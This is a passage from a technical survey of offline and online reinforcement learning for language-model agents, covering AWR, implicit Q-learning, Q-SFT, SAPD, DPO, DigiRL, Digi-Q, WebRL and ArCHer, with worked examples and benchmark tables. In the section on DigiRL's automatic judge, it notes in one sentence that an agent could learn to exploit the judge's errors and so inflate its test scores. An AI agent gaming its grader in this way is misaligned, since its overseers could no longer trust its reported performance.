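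Several rounds can make a good action likely when a policy gradient would raise its probability only slowly. In the earlier example with three search queries, the best query succeeded 80% of the time but had a probability of only 1%. A policy gradient would have needed about 180 steps to make it as likely as the usual query, which succeeded 50% of the time. Fully fitting the successes raises the best query's probability to 2.1% in one round, because 2.1% of all successes came from that query. Each round then multiplies its odds against the usual query by 1.6, so it becomes the more likely of the two after nine rounds. Each round takes many gradient steps but only one batch of attempts, which must be large enough to include the rare query.

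Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that this advantage can be large. They study a single choice between $K$ actions where the best one starts with a small probability $x$. With fresh data at every step, the number of steps can grow like $x^{-(K-1)}$. If the learner instead refreshes its data about every $1/x$ steps, the number grows like $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three actions and $x = 0.01$, these expressions are 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constant factors.

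In a simulation, on-policy training got stuck for a long time on the second-best action, while training that refreshed its data every 512 steps approached the best one. Stale data didn't help when the starting policy already favoured the best action. In that case, training eventually converged at the same speed for all refresh rates, and infrequent refreshes could delay the start. The analysis uses exact averages, so it leaves out the sampling noise that makes rare actions easy to miss.

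Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that, for tasks with many decisions, repeated rounds reach the best policy if the policy can represent any set of probabilities exactly. Brun and Sun (2026) add limits on how many rounds this takes in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. Their formula guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of the best after 15 rounds in the three-query example, but tasks with many decisions can take far longer.

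Brun and Sun's result covers only actions that the starting policy already takes. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its relative success, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. A language model gives nearly every command some tiny probability, but a command that never appears in the data gets no weight in training. For most training budgets, a command that the starting model would produce once in a million attempts therefore has almost no chance of being learned.

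## Learning from logged trajectories without new interaction

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded sessions. A shop could use it without starting environments or waiting for slow attempts, and no half-trained agent would place orders on the live site. But someone still has to collect the sessions, and developers can't be sure how well the trained agent works until they let it act.

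### What the logs leave out

As its queries improve, the agent reaches results pages that appear in no log, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. A fixed dataset never gains these pages or a record of how the agent did on them, whereas the next batch in online training would include both.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each turn of landing on an unfamiliar page, and never returns to familiar pages once it does. On average, it spends about one turn on unfamiliar pages in a 10-turn task and about 19 in a 50-turn task. The task is five times as long, but the agent spends about 18 times as many turns on unfamiliar pages.

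An agent trained only on logs also can't check its value estimates by acting. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 too high on average, and an agent that relies on the critic will choose that action. Online, the agent would try it, receive less reward than predicted and correct the critic. Offline methods therefore have to stay close to the recorded actions or lower the estimates for others. Either way, their results depend on *coverage*, which is how well the logs represent the situations and actions the trained agent will need.

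### Combining pieces of different attempts

A dataset can contain a good strategy even if no single attempt in it followed that strategy from start to finish. Suppose the shop has three logs:

1. From the results page (A), the agent opens the right shirt (B), picks the wrong size and earns 0.
2. From a category page (C), the agent opens the right shirt (B), picks the right size and earns 1.
3. From the results page (A), the agent opens a similar shirt (D), buys it and earns partial credit of 0.3.

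An agent that starts at A should open the right shirt and then pick the right size, but no log contains both steps. If AWR gives each trajectory a single weight, it gives less weight to opening the right shirt from A than to opening the similar shirt, because the first log ended in failure. Filtered behaviour cloning would copy only the second log and learn nothing about A.

Step-by-step value learning works backward from the outcomes. In the second log, B leads to a reward of 1, so reaching B is valuable wherever the agent came from. The table compares the resulting policies, using AWR's exponential weights with $\beta = 0.5$. All the trained policies pick the right size 88% of the time once they reach B.

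| Policy | Opens the right shirt from A | Buys the right shirt and size from A |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agents | 50% | 25% |
| One weight per trajectory | 35% | 31% |
| Step values, average of the actions recorded at B | 60% | 53% |
| Step values, best action recorded at B | 80% | 71% |

This works only if the value function treats B as the same situation in both logs, despite their different histories. Those histories may also affect how much B is worth. If the category page had filtered out shirts that weren't available in the right size, B would be worth less when reached from A than it was in the second log.

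Levine's *Offline RL and Large Language Models* gives an example from technical support. In one conversation, a friendly adviser calms an angry customer but gives a wrong answer. Other conversations show that customers in a good mood are more patient with long repairs. A value function could learn from these logs that calming the customer was useful, and the agent could then combine the friendly adviser's approach with another adviser's technical skill. The argument assumes that the pretrained model already represents concepts such as a customer's mood, because a small set of support logs would hardly be enough to learn them.

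### Value learning for language models

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, proposed a way to learn step values without ever evaluating an action outside the dataset. Alongside the value function $V(s)$, the method trains $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q$ learns to match $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next situation in the log. $V$ learns by minimising

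$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the recorded action is worse than the current estimate of $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, actions better and worse than the estimate count equally, so $V$ is an ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ moves $V$ toward the value of the best recorded action. In the shirt example, the two actions at B have values of 1 and 0, and $V(B)$ equals $\tau$, so reaching B is worth 0.8 when $\tau=0.8$.

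Levine and colleagues adapted the method to dialogue in 2022 as implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). Starting from a pretrained model, they trained value functions that score every token, and the agent uses these scores to choose its words. In one task, the agent asks questions to work out which picture its partner has in mind. The researchers trained three agents on the same recorded dialogues, changing the reward each time without collecting new conversations. One agent earned a reward for guessing the picture, another also lost reward for asking yes-or-no questions, and a third lost reward for any question that got an uninformative answer.

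#### Q-SFT

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) noted that value learning often did worse than plain imitation on language tasks. They suspected that part of the problem was the new output layer that predicts values, which starts with random weights and discards the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. Their method stores the values in the token probabilities instead.

Q-SFT trains two copies of the language model. One imitates the logs and so approximates the behaviour policy $\mu$. The other, $p_\theta$, also trains on the recorded tokens, but each token has the weight

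$$w(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_\theta(a'\mid s')}{\mu(a'\mid s')}$$

The method scales rewards so that $w$ lies between 0 and 1, and spreads the remaining $1-w$ evenly over all other tokens. The second copy then learns a probability of roughly $\mu(a\mid s)$ times the action's value. At B, the right size has a value of 1 and appears in half the logs, so $p_\theta$ is about 0.5. Dividing $p_\theta$ by $\mu=0.5$ recovers the value of 1, which becomes the weight for opening the shirt from A.

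The agent acts by combining the two copies, choosing each action with probability proportional to $\mu\exp(p_\theta/\beta)$. But $p_\theta$ stays small for an action that is rare in the logs, even if it's the best one, so the final policy favours it only slightly.

The table compares the methods on 100 test episodes per task. In the two guessing games, the score falls by 1 with each wrong guess. The middle column gives results for ILQL, except on WebShop, where it gives results for an offline version of another method, ArCHer.

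| Task | Imitation | Earlier value learning | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average score | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| ALFWorld, cooling an object | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Q-SFT clearly outperformed imitation but did not always outperform ILQL. The language tasks used a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and success rates on ALFWorld now exceed 90%, so the results give little indication of how the method would compare with current ones.

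#### A small critic for a frozen model

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and train only the critic. In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) trained a critic of about 11 million parameters with implicit Q-learning. At each step, a frozen language model proposes three actions on a web page, and the critic picks the one with the highest estimated value.

Using a trained critic to choose among three proposals raised success on 590 live-website tasks from 38.8% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 82.4% to 88.8% for GPT-4.1. Choosing at random gave 40.3% and 72.1%, so the gain came from the critic's choices and not from having more options. The training wasn't strictly offline, because Biré and colleagues alternated between training the critic and collecting new attempts with it. They used about 15,000 attempts for the smaller model.

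They also studied one flight-booking task that the smaller agent always failed, comparing its actions with those in a successful GPT-4.1 attempt. In about half the steps, the agent never proposed the right action, which they identify as the main bottleneck. The critic was also poor on this task, choosing the right action only 27% of the time when it was available. A random choice among three different actions would be right a third of the time. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been harmless, since there may have been other routes to the goal.

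### Weighting recorded answers

Other offline methods give every action in a recorded attempt the same weight instead of estimating a value for each step. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, the published version of their work on clarifying questions. They recorded three conversations for each question and used GPT-4o to score each conversation. One version of their method weights each conversation by its score. The other standardises the scores for each question, as GRPO does, so below-average conversations get negative weights.

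The standardised version was the most accurate in 7 of 12 comparisons with other offline methods. On one set of science questions, the model that reasoned before answering got 79.9% right when trained with this version, against 69.9% when trained to imitate only the best conversations. Without the reasoning, imitation was slightly more accurate, at 79.7% against 77.8%.

Some of these gains are hard to interpret. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 70.3%, but the average GPT-4o score fell from 5.87 to 5.59, even though that score was the reward. The untrained model may often have explained the answer well without stating it in the expected form. The experiments also avoid most of the distribution shift problem, because the simulated user follows a script. It asks for a solution, encourages the model to think harder, and then requests a final answer, regardless of what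 the model writes.

In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained language models on programs that people had submitted to coding sites. The dataset already recorded whether each program passed its tests, so training didn't require generating or running code. The programs were grouped into sets of four solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect solution in each set. They trained all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a single GPU.

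One experiment compared GRPO's advantages with the exponential of those advantages. If two solutions pass a test and two fail, each passing solution has an advantage of +1 and an exponential weight of 2.72, and each failing solution has an advantage of −1 and a weight of 0.37. The table shows the percentage of problems that the larger model solved.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Competition, best of 10 attempts |
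|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Imitation | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| GRPO advantages | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Exponential weights | 7.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

Imitation worked best on easy problems and the two offline methods on the hardest. The smaller model did much better with exponential weights than with GRPO's advantages, solving 2.15% of interview problems against 0.59%. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need a different reward scale. Another possible reason is that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the model learns to prefer some human solutions to others without becoming more likely to produce human solutions overall. A model that can hardly write a working program probably needs the imitation that positive weights provide. On a test of simple Python problems, none of the offline methods improved the larger model. The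 study has no online baseline, so it doesn't show how much training on new attempts would have helped.

### Training the program around the model

An agent's behaviour also depends on its *harness*, the program that decides when to call the model, run a tool or stop. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) kept the language model frozen and used AWR to train a controller for the harness. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model then carries out the operation.

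The advantage of a logged attempt is its final score minus the average for that task, and every decision in the attempt gets the same exponential weight. The controller therefore can't learn to combine parts of different attempts, as it could with a separate value for each step. But it chooses among only seven operations, so the logs can cover most of its choices far more easily than they could cover everything a language model might write.

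Yi and Song tested the controller on 20 new tasks in each of eight settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in average score from the original harness. Yi and Song used their own scoring for the two benchmarks, τ-bench retail (customer service) and DB-Bench (databases).

| Setting | AWR controller | Imitation of all logs | Check always required |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 |
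| DB-Bench | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Research | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Long memory | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| Several tools | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 |

AWR beat imitation in every setting, which is good evidence that the weights helped. But it made large gains over the original harness in only three settings. The controller also submitted too early in 25% more of the research attempts.

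Yi and Song attribute the gains to learning when to check and revise. On τ-bench retail, however, the controller checked its work before submitting in only 17.2% of attempts. Even if every check had turned a score of 0 into a 1, the average would have risen by 17.2 points, less than the 18.2 they measured, so other changes in the controller's behaviour must have contributed.

### New replies to old histories

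*SAPD* (Step-Advantage Policy Distillation; Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write new actions but never carries them out. From each recorded attempt, it extracts the history that preceded each action. Given one of these histories, the 1.5-billion-parameter *student* being trained writes eight possible replies. A frozen 3-billion-parameter *teacher*, already trained on the task, then scores them.

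The score of reply $i$ compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give its action tokens:

$$r_i=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{action}}\big[\log\pi_T(y_{i,k})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,k})\big],\qquad A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)$$

If the student opens the third shirt with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher with 0.6, that reply scores $\log 3$, or 1.10. If the student opens the first shirt with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher with 0.2, that reply scores −0.92. In a group of only these two replies, the advantages would be +1.01 and −1.01. They measure agreement with the teacher, so they don't show whether an action would succeed.

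An unfamiliar history can make the teacher's probabilities unreliable. If it lowers every token's score by the same amount and the actions have equal lengths, subtracting the group average removes the error. This subtraction can't remove errors that favour one action over another. Training also includes a separate teacher signal for every token and rules against repeated actions and malformed output.

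The table shows accuracy for the search questions and success rates for the other tasks. The first two rows also show results from training the 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Imitation-trained" and "GRPO-trained" describe how the teacher was trained.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90.6% | 51.6% | 37.0% |
| Online GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 37.7% |
| SAPD, imitation-trained teacher | 96.6% | 59.4% | 38.8% |
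| SAPD, GRPO-trained teacher | 69.3% | 53.4% | 41.3% |

SAPD with the imitation-trained teacher beat online GRPO on all three tasks, but the comparison isn't equal because SAPD had a larger teacher and recorded demonstrations to learn from. With 128 test episodes per evaluation, the gap on WebShop could also be due to chance.

On WebShop, the GRPO-trained teacher succeeded more often than the imitation-trained one (64.8% against 59.7%) but produced a worse student. Diao and colleagues point out that the recorded histories came from imitation data and may have been unfamiliar to the GRPO-trained teacher. Distribution shift can therefore affect the model that scores the actions as well as the model that learns from them.

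SAPD was also faster than online distillation, in which the student acts in the environment and the teacher scores its replies. Each training step was 12.4 times as fast on ALFWorld, 10.9 times as fast on WebShop and 4.7 times as fast on search questions, and total training time fell by factors of 12.0, 4.8 and 2.3, respectively.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

To measure what fresh data adds, researchers have to hold the learning method constant. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same question. It minimises

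$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ the worse one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to a reference model. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't require the answers to come from the current policy.

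The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the generator received new weights. In the offline runs, all answers came from the starting model. In the *semi-online* runs, the generator kept producing answers but received new weights only every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The maths columns show accuracy, and the chat column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to a baseline answer.

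| Training | NuminaMath | Math500 | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, offline | 36.4% | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 39.3% | 58.9% | unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 39.4% | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights after every update | 39.6% | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new weights after every update | 38.8% | 58.1% | 75.2% |

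On NuminaMath, offline training achieved 44% of the gain from fully online DPO, while sending new weights to the model that generates the data every 100 updates achieved 95%. The data therefore has to come from a fairly recent model, but not necessarily the latest one. The acceptable delay depends on the task, since training on chat was too unstable with a delay of 100 updates and the settings used.

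Semi-online training lets the system generate many answers in parallel without waiting for each update, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed. For agents, it would reduce waiting but still require environments. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest using it for agents, but they tested only single answers, which can't lead the model into new situations. Staying offline may therefore hurt performance more for agents. Their experiments also didn't equalise total computing time, so they don't show which approach works best for a fixed amount of it.

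Offline training can be smoother than online training. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) trains one model to propose problems and another to solve them. For the solver, three training measures varied 27% to 37% less offline than online. For the proposer, the difference was small, and one measure varied slightly more offline. Smoother training doesn't guarantee a better model. The DPO runs also had stability problems. In some online maths runs with a fixed reference model, answers suddenly became very short and rewards fell.

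### Why fresh data helps

The DPO results fit the idea that coverage matters. As the model changes, it starts to write answers that the starting model rarely produced, and the offline pairs contain little information about those answers. The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes similar evidence from Tang and colleagues. In their experiments, models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but models trained online wrote better answers, and using larger models didn't close that gap.

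Coverage is harder to measure in advance. In Yi and Song's logs, a measure of slack seemed to predict how much accuracy would improve, but the correlation weakened when they recalibrated the coding verifier, which had been giving nearly every attempt close to the maximum score.

A related explanation is that a model needs to learn from its own mistakes. The offline DPO runs, whose answers all came from the same model before training, show that old mistakes aren't enough. Diao and colleagues' experiments show that current mistakes aren't always enough either, because a model's own replies are useful only if the training signal distinguishes good ones from bad ones. When the student trained on its own replies using only the imitation-trained teacher's score for each token, without step advantages or rules, accuracy on search questions was 11.9%, compared with 37.0% for imitating the recorded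 actions. Adding the rules raised it to 38.6%.

Forgetting can explain why a model loses earlier skills, but not why offline training does worse on the task the model is currently learning. Diao and colleagues trained the student on WebShop, then ALFWorld, then search questions, and retested it after each stage.

| After training on | WebShop, SAPD | WebShop, imitation | ALFWorld, SAPD | ALFWorld, imitation |
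|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 52.3% | 51.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | 57.0% | 22.7% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Search questions | 50.8% | 2.3% | 90.5% | 7.8% |

SAPD and imitation learned the search task about equally well, but imitation almost erased the earlier skills. Neither method used the environment during training, so a lack of interaction can't explain the difference. SAPD trains on replies the student already tends to write, which probably changes the model less than copying replies from another source. The teacher and the rules may also have helped.

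Online training alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train a model on maths, then on chat. Its Math500 score reached 58.7% after the maths training but fell to 33.3% after the chat training, below the 47.4% it had before any training. When they trained the original model on maths and chat together, it reached 57.3%.

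## Device-control agents trained offline and online

In 2024 and 2025, a group centred on UC Berkeley trained the same small phone agent both from recordings alone and with new interaction. The group's DigiRL (2024) is a variant of AWR that imitates only recorded steps whose advantage is high enough. Its later method, Digi-Q (2025), trains a critic to compare actions that the agent never carried out.

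The agent is AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on human demonstrations. It receives an instruction and a screenshot of an Android phone, and outputs a basic action, such as a tap at given coordinates or text to type. The instructions come from the Android in the Wild dataset. The general tasks involve everyday searches and apps, and each attempt is limited to 10 steps. The shopping tasks involve finding products on real shopping sites, and the limit is 20 steps.

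### Emulators and an automatic judge

DigiRL ran up to 64 emulators at once, each a program that imitates a complete phone. The emulators ran on ordinary processors spread over several machines, while a separate machine with GPUs trained the model. If each step takes 10 seconds, including page loading, a full 20-step shopping attempt takes 200 seconds. At that rate, 1,296 attempts would take three days on one emulator and a little over an hour on 64.

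A live shopping site doesn't show whether the agent has completed its task, so DigiRL used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge. The judge's average error against human judgment was 2.8%, the same rate as in the earlier grader example. As in that example, its recorded successes are least reliable when real successes are rare. The same judge scored the final tests, so if the agent learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its test scores would rise too.

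### Choosing which steps to imitate

DigiRL trains a value function to predict from each screen whether the attempt will succeed. It then combines two estimates of how good a step was:

$$A_t=\lambda^{H-t}R+\left(1-\lambda^{H-t}\right)\big(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)$$

$H$ is the last step of the attempt, $R$ is the final reward and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Near the end of an attempt, the formula gives most weight to the actual outcome. At earlier steps, it gives more weight to the change in predicted success, because many later events, such as a page failing to load, can affect the outcome.

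Plain AWR would turn these advantages into exponential weights. DigiRL instead discards every step whose advantage is below a threshold and imitates the rest with equal weight. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold as 1 divided by the step limit, which is 0.05 for shopping. The table applies this rule to the failed shirt purchase from the first section, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

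| Action | Weight of the outcome | Change in predicted success | Advantage | Imitated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right shirt | 0.25 | +0.3 | +0.23 | Yes |
| Select size L | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | No |
| Press "Buy" | 1 | not used | 0 | No |

Filtered behaviour cloning would discard this whole attempt because it failed, whereas DigiRL keeps the one good step. DigiRL can also remove a bad step from a successful attempt. If a detour three steps before the end lowers the predicted success from 0.6 to 0.5, its advantage is 0.04, just below the threshold.

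DigiRL uses a second value function to predict the success rate for each task from the instruction alone. It subtracts this prediction from the outcome and gives priority to the attempts with the largest differences. A success scores 0.9 on a task that the agent completes 10% of the time, but only 0.1 on one that it completes 90% of the time. This works as a curriculum without anyone sorting the tasks by difficulty, because a task gets no priority if the agent never completes it and loses priority once the agent has mastered it.

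In ablations on the shopping tasks, removing the step-level estimator, the curriculum or the hard filter each made the agent worse.

### What new interaction added

DigiRL trains first on recorded attempts and then on new ones. To measure the effect of interaction, it compares this approach with purely offline training on roughly the same number of attempts. The table shows success rates on test tasks.

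| Training | General | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, offline | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning, with online data | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, with online data | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Training on fresh attempts raised DigiRL's success rate by 9.1 percentage points on general tasks and 21.4 on shopping tasks. The number of attempts was similar, so the gain came from which ones the agent learned from. Filtered behaviour cloning with fresh data beat offline DigiRL by 12 points on shopping tasks, so the source of the data mattered more there than the learning rule. The two methods did about equally well on general tasks.

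Each test used 96 tasks, and the developers repeated the online experiments only twice. If the attempts were independent, DigiRL's lead over filtered behaviour cloning would be about two standard errors on each set of tasks. That is reasonable evidence that DigiRL's filtering helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The effect of online interaction on the shopping tasks is much clearer.

The developers also froze a trained agent and kept testing it on live sites. Its success rate fell as the sites changed, while an agent that continued to train kept up with the changes. An offline agent faces this problem from the start because it learns from recordings of older versions of the sites.

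### DigiRL on websites

*WEBRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared DigiRL with other methods on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website. All the trained agents were first trained to imitate human demonstrations.

| Method | GLM-4, 9B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| AWR | 27.9% | 28.5% |
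| DigiRL | 31.5% | 30.3% |
| WebRL | 43.0% | 42.4% |

AWR beat filtered behaviour cloning by 3 to 6 points, and DigiRL beat AWR by 2 to 4. The second gap may not be due to DigiRL's estimator alone, because DigiRL also collected new attempts. Later papers often reuse these results. For example, *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) takes its AWR and DigiRL scores from WebRL, so its agreement with WebRL adds no evidence about either method.

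DigiRL trains on a fixed set of tasks, whereas WebRL generates new ones based on those the agent has failed. WebRL keeps a new task only if the critic predicts a success rate between 5% and 75%, and uses GPT-4o to remove tasks that the websites don't support.

WebRL also replaces weighted imitation with a regression:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-A(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

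WebRL's reference policy is the model from the previous phase of training. The loss is zero when an action's new probability is $e^{A/\beta}$ times its probability under that policy. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an advantage of −0.25, that factor is 0.61, so the loss pushes the action's probability down to 61% of its old value and no further. AWR would instead use 0.61 as a weight and still train the model to imitate the bad action. Because WebRL lowers the probability of a failed action directly, it can learn from that action without needing a better one from the same situation.

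The third difference is how WebRL reuses old data. It stores only successful attempts, and retrains only on actions to which the current model gives a probability between roughly 0.5 and 0.95. In a test of the first training phase, this gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% when training on all stored actions, 27.9% on only the most probable ones, and 23.0% on only the least probable ones. Without any stored data, performance got worse from phase to phase.

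These gains don't carry over fully to other models. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with both methods. DigiRL reached 33.3% and WebRL 35.1%, a difference of three tasks, while imitation alone reached 30.9%. They also retested the WebRL model that Qi and colleagues had released and measured 38.8%, below the published 42.4%.

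Their own method, MiRA, reached 43.0% success with the same Gemma model. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each task into subgoals and trains a second critic to predict progress through them. The agent earns a small reward whenever the predicted progress rises. Without this critic, success levelled off at about 35%. On these tasks, assigning credit better within an attempt seems to have mattered more than the difference between DigiRL and WebRL.

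### ArCHer, a critic for whole turns

Digi-Q took its critic from *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for text agents designed to reuse old attempts without estimating a value for every token. In the *ArCHer* experiments, ILQL, which does estimate a value for every token, took more than ten days to converge on a task that filtered behaviour cloning finished in less than one day.

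Like Turn-PPO, ArCHer treats a whole turn as one action, but it trains two value functions on all attempts collected so far:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

$Q$ scores a particular action, as in implicit Q-learning, but here $V$ is the plain average of $Q$ over actions the current policy would take. To update the policy, the model writes a new reply to a recorded situation, the critic scores it, and a policy gradient treats the score as the reward for that turn. The reply never reaches the environment, so the system needs new attempts mainly to keep the critic accurate and can update the policy many times between them.

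Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on word games and WebShop, with a GPT-2 policy of about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the agent loses a point for every question it asks. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. PPO improved steadily in this game only with at least 1,024 new attempts per update. In another guessing game, ArCHer learned erratically when it kept only the latest 48 attempts, and keeping more old data in larger buffers prevented this.

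A similar method, CHAI, keeps the policy frozen and uses the critic to choose among five candidate replies. It improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up performing worse, probably because it could only choose replies that the frozen policy generated.

### Digi-Q's critic

Bai and colleagues applied this kind of critic to phone control. They began with LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, and found that it often couldn't predict the effect of a tap. It might describe an eBay page correctly but be wrong about whether tapping a given spot would open a new page. A critic built on such a model tends to ignore the action and score only the screen, so it can't tell a good tap from a bad one.

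They addressed this in three stages:

1. They compared the screenshots before and after each recorded action and labelled the action "yes" if the screen had changed substantially and "no" otherwise. LLaVA then learned to predict the label from the first screenshot and the action.
2. They froze LLaVA and trained small value networks on its internal representations, using ArCHer's two equations. This stage trained only about 1% of the parameters.
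3. They sampled 16 actions for each recorded screen from a copy of the old agent and had the critic score them. The new agent learned to imitate the best one, provided that its advantage exceeded the threshold.

None of these stages requires new interaction. The third differs most from AWR. Suppose a screen has one good action, which the old agent takes 10% of the time. That action appears in only 10% of the visits to the screen that AWR trains on. A sample of 16 actions from the old agent has an 81% chance of containing it, and an accurate critic would then select it. If the old agent takes the action only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 15%. Success rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of sampled actions from 1 to 16.

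The next table compares the methods on test tasks. The offline methods used 1,008 recorded attempts for general tasks and 1,296 for shopping. Online DigiRL started with 512 recorded attempts.

| Method | General | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
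| DigiRL, with online data | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q came close to online DigiRL on both sets of tasks without collecting any new attempts. It beat offline DigiRL by 12.2 and 10.4 points, which Bai and colleagues report as an average relative gain of 21.2%.

Online DigiRL scored 57.3% on shopping here, almost 10 points less than in 2024. Bai and colleagues attribute most of the drop in shopping scores to changes in the websites. Newegg had started to block the agent often, and Costco's site prevented it from pressing Enter. Scores can therefore mostly be compared within this table, but not between the two papers.

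Digi-Q's advantage depended heavily on its critic. The researchers changed the critic and kept the best-of-16 step:

| Critic | Success on shopping |
|---|---|
| LLaVA without the extra training on screen changes | 31.9% |
| Trained to predict final outcomes directly | 37.5% |
| Smaller image and text models, as in DigiRL | 47.6% |
| Full Digi-Q critic | 58.0% |

With the smaller models, Digi-Q did no better than offline DigiRL, so sampling 16 actions isn't enough unless the critic can distinguish between them. A larger critic isn't enough either, because LLaVA without the extra training gave the worst result.

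The second row shows the benefit of learning backward, screen by screen, instead of directly from final outcomes. This lets the critic combine attempts, as in the three shopping logs of the previous section. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one recorded attempt succeeded after many unnecessary steps, and another was short but failed. The trained agent completed the task by a short route that neither attempt had followed to the end.

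Training a whole model to predict values in this way worked poorly. The critic's accuracy on 483 human-labelled screens eventually fell during training, while that of the small networks on a frozen model stayed stable.

### The same critic with three policy updates

On the shopping tasks, Bai and colleagues also kept the critic fixed and changed how the policy learned from it. The last column gives the KL divergence between the trained policy and the recorded behaviour.

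| Policy update | Success | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% ± 1.3 | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% ± 4.7 | 7.15 |
| Imitation of the best of 16 | 58.0% ± 2.1 | 3.28 |

AWR succeeded on 19.4% of the 96 test tasks, compared with 25.0% for the agent that had produced the data. That difference of about five tasks could be due to chance, but the gap of almost 39 points between AWR and the best-of-16 method is too large for that.

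#### Is AWR too conservative?

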